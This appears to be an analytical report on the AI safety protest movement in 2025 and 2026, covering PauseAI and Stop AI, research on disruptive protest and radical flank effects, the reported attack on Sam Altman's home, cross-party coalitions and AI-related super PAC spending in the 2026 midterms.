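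AI safety advocates can't easily copy the nonviolent civil rights protests, which gained much of their influence from national newspaper and television coverage of brutality against protesters. A march past an AI company's headquarters seldom leads to such violence.

### The activist's dilemma

Peaceful, orderly protests are easy for the press to ignore, which tempts activists to do something more disruptive. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments on how people respond to disruptive protests. Participants read about or watched protests for causes including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Some saw moderate protests, and others saw extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property.

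In all six experiments by Feinberg and colleagues, people supported the movement less when its protests were extreme. In five, they also supported the cause itself less. Participants' politics made little difference. People considered the extreme actions immoral and therefore identified less with the protesters.

The experiments ensured that every participant paid attention to the protest. Outside the experiments, many people would never have heard of a quieter protest, and even unpopular extreme actions can put pressure on institutions. Groups therefore face a dilemma, because the actions most likely to get attention are also likely to lose them support. This dilemma matters more to a group that needs votes than to one that wants a company to answer a letter.

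A hunger strike may partly avoid the dilemma. Feinberg and colleagues defined extreme actions as ones people see as harmful to others or highly disruptive, and a hunger striker mostly harms himself. But they did not test hunger strikes, and some people may see one as blackmail or a sign of instability.

### What AI safety protesters have done

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first protest took place outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute inspired the group's name, and *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the institute has become the group's largest single funder. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist, leads a separate American organisation, PauseAI US. She vets volunteers and closely controls the organisation's messages to keep it from being associated with extreme views.

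PauseAI also has its members approach politicians as constituents, as it did for the British parliamentarians' letter to Google DeepMind. Other supporters have lobbied members of the European Parliament. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's own account, describes a weekend event after which several participants met their representatives. The group hopes to work with one member of the parliament, Brando Benifei, on rules for AI systems that companies use only internally, which the EU's AI Act leaves out. It doesn't claim that the meetings have changed the law.

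Two former members, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, wanted to go further and use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which has concentrated on OpenAI. A judge barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises after an arrest there, and he went to jail in December 2025 for allegedly violating the order.

Activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike in 2025. Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic for 30 days, demanding that the company stop racing to build dangerous AI, as Futurism reported. Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office. He had found an earlier PauseAI protest too short and too small, and told the publication Transformer that you pressure a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". The strikes got press coverage, but Anthropic did not pause development.

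Trazzi then founded Stop the AI Race, which organised the San Francisco march of 21 March 2026 from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI. The organisers asked the chief executive of every major AI company to commit publicly to a pause if all the others paused too, with independent auditors to check compliance (Stop The AI Race, 2026). They said Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already "taken the first step". Trazzi had fasted outside Hassabis's offices a few months earlier, but the organisers' page does not show that the fast influenced him.

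An executive who makes this promise gives up nothing until every competitor has made it, so the demand is much easier to grant than an immediate pause. It also removes the common excuse that one company can't slow down alone. The novelist Robin Sloan joined another march in July because of this demand. Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. But a promise that depends on everyone else can also have no effect for years, and four months after the first march the organisers were still asking for it.

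The main protests of 2026 were small.

| Date | Place | Reported turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | More than 300 | AI company heads should publicly back a pause |
| 21 March | San Francisco | "Dozens" to nearly 200 | Each company head should commit to pausing if all the others do |
| 17 September | San Francisco | About two dozen, or "dozens" | A pause, a global treaty and a local state of emergency |
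| 20 October | 50 US cities and college campuses | About two dozen outside OpenAI | A freeze until the public and Congress set rules |
| 14 November | San Francisco | About 150 | A US–China treaty banning superintelligence |
| 21 November | London | Hundreds | Tighter regulation and a halt to the most advanced models |

The figure for the February march comes from PauseAI (2026), which organised it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. For the March protest, Futurism reported nearly 200 people, while Campbell's (2026) local television report, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, said "dozens". Trazzi called it the largest AI safety protest in American history, but Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* noted that the crowd would have fitted into a couple of commuter train carriages, and that the marchers were mostly men and nearly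 all white. A politician could reasonably conclude that a narrow group of people cared a great deal about the issue.

The Hugging Face break-in did not lead to large street protests. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen people at the September protest, two months after the break-in and during a technology conference with tens of thousands of visitors. *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (News, 2026) put London's turnout in the hundreds both before and after the break-in. The October walkout reached many more places, but some of its demands were only loosely connected with safety. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reported that the local organiser in Denver wanted a statewide moratorium on AI and limits on data centres.

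The protesters also changed their targets during the year. In March they addressed only the companies. In September they ended at San Francisco's City Hall, where they asked the mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency, and they urged employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to resign. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) quotes Trazzi's explanation that company leaders had asked the American government for regulation but had been turned down. By November the protesters were addressing their demand to Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were about to meet at a summit in Shenzhen. According to enikos.gr, the organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities, including Paris, Montreal and Berlin. Only governments can impose a binding treaty, but 150 protesters in California have far less influence on two presidents than they might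 have on a nearby company.

Local campaigns against data centres have won more than the AI safety marches. Seattle halted new data centres in June 2026, and Spokane and Pierce County also adopted moratoriums, according to Common Dreams' *'Halt the Out-of-Control Tech Oligarchs'*. The residents had an advantage over the marchers because they expected the buildings to harm them directly and their own councils could block construction. These campaigns show that protest about AI can change policy, though a data centre that Seattle refuses may be built elsewhere.

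Some advocates hope for a much larger movement. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) looks for lessons in the American campaign to freeze nuclear weapons. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York, and the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for a freeze the following year. The movement was thousands of times larger than the November march in San Francisco, but the government did not freeze its arsenal. President Reagan later negotiated reductions with the Soviet Union, though historians disagree about how much the movement contributed.

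### Social Change Lab's case for a movement

Social Change Lab, a research organisation that studies protest, argued in a 2025 report that AI safety needed a social movement. It described existing advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". It argued that AI develops too fast and unpredictably for experts and officials to manage alone, and that movements could press companies and governments to be as cautious as the public wanted.

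A member of the Lab's staff set out part of the argument in an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025). The article lists several successful protests about AI but describes them as scattered and local, each about a specific harm. One of its examples is wrong, or at least badly compressed. It credits outrage over the arrest of Robert Williams, whom facial recognition had misidentified, with forcing San Francisco to ban the technology, but San Francisco passed its ban in 2019, before Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020.

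Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, told Transformer that AI safety groups should learn from the climate movement's variety of tactics. Some climate groups try to change how the public thinks, while others buy shares in energy companies or campaign for candidates. She thinks this variety works because the groups all want to limit global warming. People who worry about AI do not yet share a goal.

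The Lab's later research found that autonomous weapons worried the public more than any other AI risk and were the most likely to provoke protest, according to the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates*. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children did best, but did not test one about autonomous weapons. Neither result shows that people would join a protest.

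Social Change Lab concedes that the evidence is thin. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its application for money to test messages, it warned that without such work advocates would continue "without empirical evidence on effective strategies". The Lab's 2025 argument therefore depends largely on comparisons with other movements. Its donors include the Climate Emergency Fund, which finances disruptive climate protest, so some of its money comes from people who already believe in the method.

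### Radical flank effects

A radical flank is the part of a movement with more extreme demands or tactics than the rest. The sociologist Herbert Haines (1984) used the term "radical flank effect" for the way such groups help or harm moderate ones. The effect is positive if radicals make moderates seem reasonable or create a crisis that only moderates can settle, and negative if people blame the whole movement for what the radicals do.

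Haines looked for the effect in the American civil rights movement by tracking how much outside money moderate Black organisations received between 1957 and 1970. During this period, militant groups became prominent and riots broke out in many cities. The moderates' outside income rose substantially, and he concluded that foundations, companies and other white donors had begun supporting them in response to the militants. But donors may also have been responding to the moderates' own victories, and more funding does not necessarily mean more influence over policy. Haines's result is compatible with Wasow's, because the same riots could have increased donations to moderate organisations and helped elect a president less sympathetic to their demands.

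Radical tactics need not go with radical demands. Insulate Britain, for example, blocked major roads to demand something quite ordinary, better insulation for houses.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the effects of radical agendas and radical tactics separately. In two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change, the description of a moderate group stayed the same, while the other group in the movement had a radical agenda, radical tactics or neither. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderate group seemed less radical by comparison. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

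Advocates who demand a ban on superintelligence mainly to make safety tests look moderate can cite Gabor Simonovits's experiments in support. But those experiments measured how centrist a position appeared, while Simpson and colleagues measured support for a group. An extreme demand might therefore make a testing law look more moderate without winning any support for the organisation that proposes the law.

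The effect has also appeared outside the laboratory. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the disruption for *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that took no part, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth.

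The increase was small. The study had no control group, because nearly everyone in Britain could have heard about the protest, and a United Nations climate conference was taking place at the same time. Rogers, of Social Change Lab, was one of the researchers. Still, the study followed the same people through a real protest and found no sign that Just Stop Oil had damaged its moderate ally.

Rogers makes a larger claim for Insulate Britain. Drivers hated its roadblocks and the group said it had failed, but the Lab credits it with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups won policy changes. Rising energy prices could also explain why politicians became interested in insulation.

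None of this is evidence that attacking people helps moderates. Just Stop Oil and Insulate Britain disrupted traffic. Simpson and colleagues included violence among the radical tactics they studied, but their participants only read about the groups on a screen. Wasow studied actual violence and found that it reduced votes for the protesters' side.

### The threat at OpenAI and the attack on Altman's home

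In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told the police that Sam Kirchner, the co-founder of Stop AI, had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", Goldman reports. He had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders, during an argument in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Nobody at OpenAI was harmed. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed Kirchner and Reichstadter from the group in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

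Early on the morning of 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported that nobody was injured and that state prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, among other offences. He also faces federal charges. He has pleaded not guilty.

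According to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), he was carrying a document that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. He had also written online about extinction from AI.

The man accused of the attack had been in contact with both protest groups, PauseAI and Stop AI. He joined PauseAI's public Discord chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence, although it had flagged one as "ambiguous". In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) reports that a moderator warned him that PauseAI banned people who called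 for violence. On Stop AI's forum he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group says it told him yes, after which he stopped posting. Neither group counts him as a former member.

The attack on Altman's home was one of two that month. Four days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. McCabe (2026) examined both cases in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Exame reports that McCabe found no link between the attackers and no coordinated campaign, but thought opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism.

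Threats are much more common than attacks. Ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI* cites a CNN investigation which found that American police had responded more than 100 times in a year to threats related to data centres, very few of which led to violence. Most of this anger is about buildings, water and electricity, and AI safety groups did not organise it.

### Whether moderate groups gained or lost

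The attack quickly diverted PauseAI US's time and attention. When Elmore landed in Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, reporters wanted to know about the man accused of attacking Altman. She told Goldman that opponents were smearing the group. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack.

Some technology executives and investors accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which does not organise street protests, condemned the attempted firebombing. For a few days, groups that had spent years trying to discuss AI policy had to respond to a crime they had no part in. Anton Leicht, who opposes building a popular movement, had predicted that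 association with protesters would hurt reasonable organisations.

The wider public reacted with less hostility than Leicht might have expected. Many people on Reddit and Instagram joked about the attack or praised it, and some asked how to contribute to the suspect's bail. Because people choose whether to post, these comments are not evidence of what most people think, and someone can sympathize with an attack on a billionaire without supporting safety tests. Transformer also cites an NBC News poll in which AI had lower net favorability among voters than ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. The poll measured opinion of AI itself, and the AI safety movement could lose respect even if AI remains unpopular.

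Support for regulation did not collapse after the attack: the AI Policy Institute's poll of June 2026, two months later, still found majorities for oversight of AI. Without answers to the same questions from before April, the poll can't show whether support changed by a smaller amount. Turnout at the later marches can't show the attack's effect either, because the Hugging Face break-in gave people a new reason to attend.

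The research on radical flanks suggests why a moderate group might not have benefited. Participants in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues read about two groups side by side and could see that one was milder. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades before protesters blocked the M25. By contrast, few Americans know either PauseAI or Stop AI, and people who confuse the two similar names can't favor the more moderate group.

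Governments can also respond by watching peaceful protesters more closely. In *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of 'Terrorism'* (Hedges), the journalist Daniel Boguslaw describes more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from American security agencies and regional intelligence centres. He says they treat "anti-technology extremism" as a new threat and list as suspicious things that a peaceful protester could easily do. Officials have to investigate threats to murder councillors, but such a broad category could discourage people from attending a lawful march.

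### Whether warnings of extinction cause violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of the AI safety movement, thinks its leaders bear some responsibility for the attack. She told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people, even if nobody tells them to be violent. She fears that if they believe a few executives are about to kill everyone, attacking those executives could look like self-defence.

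The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after he became its director of public engagement. Clips had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies down.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against equating people who want a pause with people who want to destroy technology. He thinks dismissing their concerns makes violence more likely, citing the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century after nobody listened to their complaints. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports that some experts also blame the industry, because they think people become desperate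 when companies describe disruptive AI as inevitable.

Transformer points out that climate campaigners have warned of catastrophe for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. This suggests that frightening warnings seldom produce violence on their own. The comparison is weaker for warnings that name a handful of companies and give humanity only a few years, because these make the danger seem to depend on particular people.

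Even a true warning about extinction can influence a disturbed reader. Advocates can still say what they honestly believe, but the risk of violence is a reason to say clearly what people can lawfully do about it. Sizemore argues that nonviolent groups give frightened people "something other than violence to do", so groups like hers would help prevent attacks. That may be true of many people who join them. If the charges against Moreno-Gama are true, it was not enough in his case. He had been on PauseAI's server for about two years, but Elmore says he never got any further towards becoming a volunteer.

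## Coalitions, elections and the risk of partisan division

In September 2025, hundreds of people went to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, to oppose a billion-dollar data centre. According to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, more than 100 people spoke and the meeting ran past two in the morning. No AI safety group has had that kind of turnout from one small town. Advocates who want similar turnout need allies, and most of their possible allies worry about something other than extinction.

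### Where demands meet and part

Allies bring members, money and access to politicians who would ignore a safety group. But each ally also has a complaint that a government could resolve without making advanced AI any safer. The table gives an example for each ally.

| Possible ally | Demand that could also reduce severe risks | Settlement that might leave those risks untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Review before companies automate important work | Retraining and compensation |
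| Artists | Openness about training data | Royalties |
| Parents | Testing and legal liability for chatbots | Age limits |
| Opponents of data centres | A halt to new computing capacity | Lower electricity bills or a different site |
| Religious and nationalist conservatives | Human control over AI | Cutting China off from American technology |
| The populist left | Public control over AI companies | Higher taxes on their profits |

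Some researchers want safety advocates to adopt these causes. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) call for support for displaced workers and for collective licensing, which would pay artists when companies train AI on their work. They also argue that replacing workers could weaken people's influence over society, a concern close to loss of control. But they criticise companies for keeping their AI closed to outsiders, whereas an advocate who fears that criminals will misuse a powerful model may want the company to guard it more closely.

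The disagreement over data-centre water use is about facts. Nearly two thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water, and press reports cite water more than any other reason for local opposition. Understanding AI argues that data centres use little water compared with factories or farms, and many AI safety advocates agree. The complaint about electricity is better founded, because data centres use a lot of it and other customers sometimes pay for the new infrastructure.

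Advocates who repeat a claim about water that they believe is false may win allies in Howell, but they will give opponents a reason to doubt what they say about superintelligence. Correcting residents in public could lose those allies. It is safer to support residents on electricity costs, or on their right to decide what a company builds nearby, and to raise water use only where local figures show a shortage.

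### Leicht's case against a popular movement

Shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared in September 2025, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that these alliances would do more harm than good. He gave four main reasons, apart from the fear that protesters will discredit moderate groups.

He first argues that people who join a movement commit themselves to a specific demand, and changing it can feel like betrayal. But nobody yet knows which AI policies will be most useful, and the answer changes with the technology. A movement that demanded a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on computing power, would soon have found its demand unworkable. Whistleblower protection is easier to defend but too modest to inspire a mass movement.

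Campaigners can make their demands last longer by not tying them to a particular model, as with the 2025 statement on superintelligence and PauseAI's call for a moratorium. Social Change Lab treats the speed of AI development as a reason to want a movement, but someone would still have to persuade the movement's members to drop a demand that was no longer useful.

Leicht also argues that supporters could not tell whether they were winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits when the figures justify it, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Some apparent victories could even make matters worse, for example if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept using them internally.

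A movement can track substitute measures, such as whether inspectors have access to a company's models. Since the Hugging Face break-in, it can also count incidents. But a law requiring companies to report incidents would probably raise the count at first, so supporters would see the numbers worsen just after a success. This premise is a good reason to choose milestones carefully, but less of a reason not to organise.

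He then predicts that stronger causes will take over the movement, because few people will march over a complicated argument about loss of control and organisers will appeal instead to fears about jobs, inequality and the environment. There is some evidence for this. After the London march of February 2026, which PauseAI organised with Pull the Plug, Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction from AI, complained of "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". Michaël Trazzi, who organised a march in San Francisco the following month, told Understanding AI that he had chosen to demand a conditional pause because company employees might support it, and had not tried to hold the largest possible protest. Most of the marchers its reporter met were worried about AI killing people, so the narrow demand seems to have kept the march on its subject but made the crowd smaller.

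Leicht's last premise is about authenticity. A politician who hears from 5,000 opponents of AI cares less about those 5,000 votes than about the much larger number of people who may feel the same way. If a safety funder turns out to have recruited and organised them, they are weaker evidence of what everyone else thinks. Leicht reports that senior Trump administration officials were already tracking safety money and dismissing advice they could link to major funders. He fears they would come to dismiss spontaneous support as well.

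PauseAI is vulnerable to this charge because the Future of Life Institute is its largest single funder. Its supporters can reply that every lasting movement has organisers and donors, and that a constituent who writes to a representative is still a real constituent. Votes are much harder to dismiss than letters, and American voters have since cast many votes on data centres.

Leicht proposes a set of narrow organisations that each speak for one constituency, such as workers or artists. His model is Encode, a youth group that supported legislation against sexual images of children. A narrow group is harder for another cause to capture, and its mistakes do less damage to safety organisations. Encode later co-sponsored a law on the most advanced AI, so a group that starts with a narrow issue can later take on others.

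But narrow groups would also face the problem of authenticity. If a safety funder paid for an artists' group and hid its reasons, the discovery would do more damage than anything PauseAI risks, because PauseAI states its purpose openly. Narrow groups may also settle for the narrow remedies in the table. Understanding AI objects to avoiding mass politics on the simpler ground that safety advocates are too few to build a large movement without allies.

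### The defeat of the moratorium on state laws

Leicht's main example of authentic support is the vote on state AI laws in July 2025. That May, the US House passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI rules for ten years. The Senate's version tied this moratorium to federal money for broadband. Technology companies supported the moratorium because they did not want to follow 50 sets of rules.

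People opposed the moratorium for different reasons. Democrats wanted to keep state protections for consumers, and Republican governors did not want to lose their powers to Washington. Steve Bannon campaigned against it among Trump's supporters, calling it a gift to big technology companies. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, which has a large music industry, was worried about children and artists. She negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main defender in the Senate, but withdrew her support a day later and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

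The margin exaggerates the agreement, because Cruz voted to remove the moratorium too once he knew he had lost. The allies also only had to agree on opposing the moratorium, and could still want different kinds of state law. An alliance would have to settle those differences to write a law together.

Leicht thinks the opposition succeeded because senators believed it came from the grassroots. PauseAI took part, but he writes that its contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's. The vote is therefore good evidence that left and right together can block a measure the industry wants, but much weaker evidence that AI safety groups can create such an alliance. The dispute continued in December 2025, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

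### Two actions on the left

On 25 March 2026, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced a bill to ban the construction of data centres "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation". Sanders gave reasons that could appeal to a wide range of allies, including jobs, privacy, democracy and human survival.

The bill would turn local anger into pressure for a national law, since companies that wanted to build data centres would have a reason to help Congress agree on one. It would also slow the growth of the computing power that developers need to train larger models. But companies could keep training models in their existing data centres or build new ones abroad. And unless Congress agreed on what "comprehensive" meant, a weak law could end the ban.

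Congress has shown more interest in a smaller remedy. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported in September that the House was about to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would shield households from higher energy bills caused by data centres. The bill would help residents who complain about electricity costs, but it would not restrict what companies train in the data centres.

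Students took a more confrontational approach on 10 August 2026, when more than 30 of them occupied the lobby of OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington. The Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, had just held a training session with QuitGPT and the Young Democratic Socialists of America. Common Dreams (2026) reported that police arrested 13 people, by Sunrise's count. The students' banner read "Stop Stealing Our Future", and some signs accused OpenAI of buying senators.

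The students talked about jobs, clean drinking water and money in politics, not superintelligence, even though the Hugging Face break-in had become public only weeks earlier. Sunrise's director said that technology billionaires were "sending us careening into fascism", which few Republicans could endorse. Leicht could cite the sit-in as a case of other causes dominating opposition to AI. But these groups did not take over a safety movement. They had their own members and would have protested even if safety advocates had organised no one, so safety advocates could not have kept AI out of mass politics by staying out themselves.

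### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026, the Future of Life Institute tried to bring the different critics together at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day meeting in Washington attended by nearly 300 people. The speakers and guests included Sanders, Bannon, members of Congress from both parties, clergy, actors and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. In March the institute had published 33 principles for the movement, including that humans should stay in charge of AI and that companies should be held responsible for its effects.

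These broad principles helped attract people to the event, but the speakers disagreed about policy. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories and "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). A treaty needs inspectors or technical contacts in both countries, and Bannon's policy would remove most of the contacts that already exist.

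Other Republicans at the assembly were under pressure from their own party. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative representative from Texas, said friends in his party had "scolded" him for raising questions about AI. He also suspected that company leaders such as Dario Amodei wanted regulation to gain a monopoly. The day before, Trump had posted repeatedly that fears about AI were a "HOAX". Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had introduced a bill on independent evaluators with the Republican Jay Obernolte, said the president's attacks made it harder for her Republican colleagues to act.

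*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. The assembly may have encouraged her, but Amodei and Sam Altman had already called for a slower pace the weekend before. No Republican leader moved in the same direction. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States.

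### Money in the 2026 midterms

Advocates and companies also tried to influence who was elected to Congress through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Most of the spending figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and those for Guardrails Alliance come from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

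| Group | Position | Reported spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules that override state laws | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided |
| Public First | Stricter rules | More than $63 million | 10 of its 17 candidates won |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposition to candidates backed by the industry | More than $1 million against two candidates and $300,000 for another | Both opponents lost and its own candidate won |

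Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate does not show that its spending was more effective. Its donors included investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Public First could therefore match the industry's spending, which no safety group could have done with small donations. But its ties to Anthropic give people like Roy grounds to suspect that one AI company is using regulation against another.

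Public First's spending also set it against the populist left. In North Carolina it spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a Democratic commission on AI, defeat a challenger whom Sanders had endorsed. In San Francisco it gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, whose opponents included a former chief of staff to Ocasio-Cortez. Both won seats. After such contests, Sanders's supporters may be less willing to help a campaign that needs them to secure a ban.

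The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York that June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future showed other politicians that writing an AI law could bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising, but it did not keep a supporter of AI safety out of the seat.

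The victory also drew protests from OpenAI employees, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis. Then two committees linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into the Senate race in South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Their candidate, Darline Graham, lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

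On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures by Stan's count, while NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted to restrict them. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. That figure combines two industries, so it is weak evidence about AI money alone.

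Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping them, though it is hard to tell how much. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes national conditions that strongly disadvantaged Republicans, who lost in places where AI was not the main issue. In the exit polls reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026), more than half of voters called data centres a major factor, but not the most important one. Someone who votes against a nearby data centre may not care whether Congress restricts superintelligence.

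The results could still make politicians fear voters more than the industry's money on this issue. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects that to happen in Congress. Some politicians had already opposed the industry despite its spending. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

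Democrats can hold hearings and demand documents from companies on their own, but they need Republican support to pass an AI law because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. The industry needs to keep only enough senators on its side to block a vote.

### How an issue becomes partisan

American voters have not yet divided over AI as politicians have begun to. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that in a New York Times and Siena poll in September 2026, after a summer of AI incidents, voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats on AI. At the midterms, most Republicans told CBS News pollsters that they did not want a data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. The AI Policy Institute's June poll had found that similarly large majorities in both parties supported an off switch.

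Democrats and Republicans once held similar views on climate change. In 1997, about half of each party told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap (2011) found in a decade of Gallup polls that education was associated with greater concern among Democrats but not among Republicans. Explaining the science better would therefore probably not have closed the gap.

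Party leaders seem to have mattered more. Robert Brulle and colleagues (2012) found that politicians' statements and votes, along with the state of the economy, had a large effect on changes in Americans' concern about the climate, while new scientific information had very little. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) found that American news reports on climate change carried more messages from Democrats than from Republican sceptics, and that Democratic messages tended to come before rises in scepticism. They concluded that some Republican voters had turned against the cause because they disliked the people promoting it.

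If AI follows the same pattern, advocates' choice of messenger could matter as much as what they demand. Sanders and Greg Casar, who leads the progressive caucus in the House, sponsor the ban on superintelligence, and dozens of Democrats won in November after campaigning against technology companies. Jon Ossoff, re-elected to the Senate in Georgia, mentioned human extinction in his victory speech. These politicians bring the subject to more people, but they also make it sound more like a Democratic cause. Trump's "hoax" posts also give his supporters a reason to reject it.

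The comparison with climate change is imperfect because climate campaigners had few allies like Bannon, Blackburn and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who attack AI companies as fiercely as many Democrats do. Republicans also have an electoral reason to reconsider. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the party's promise to "beat China" had not resonated with voters where it was most needed.

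Advocates can keep a bill from becoming identified with one party by finding a Republican sponsor before they announce it and by letting conservatives give their own reasons for supporting it. This takes time and usually means asking for less. For example, Trahan and Obernolte agreed on independent evaluators rather than a ban.

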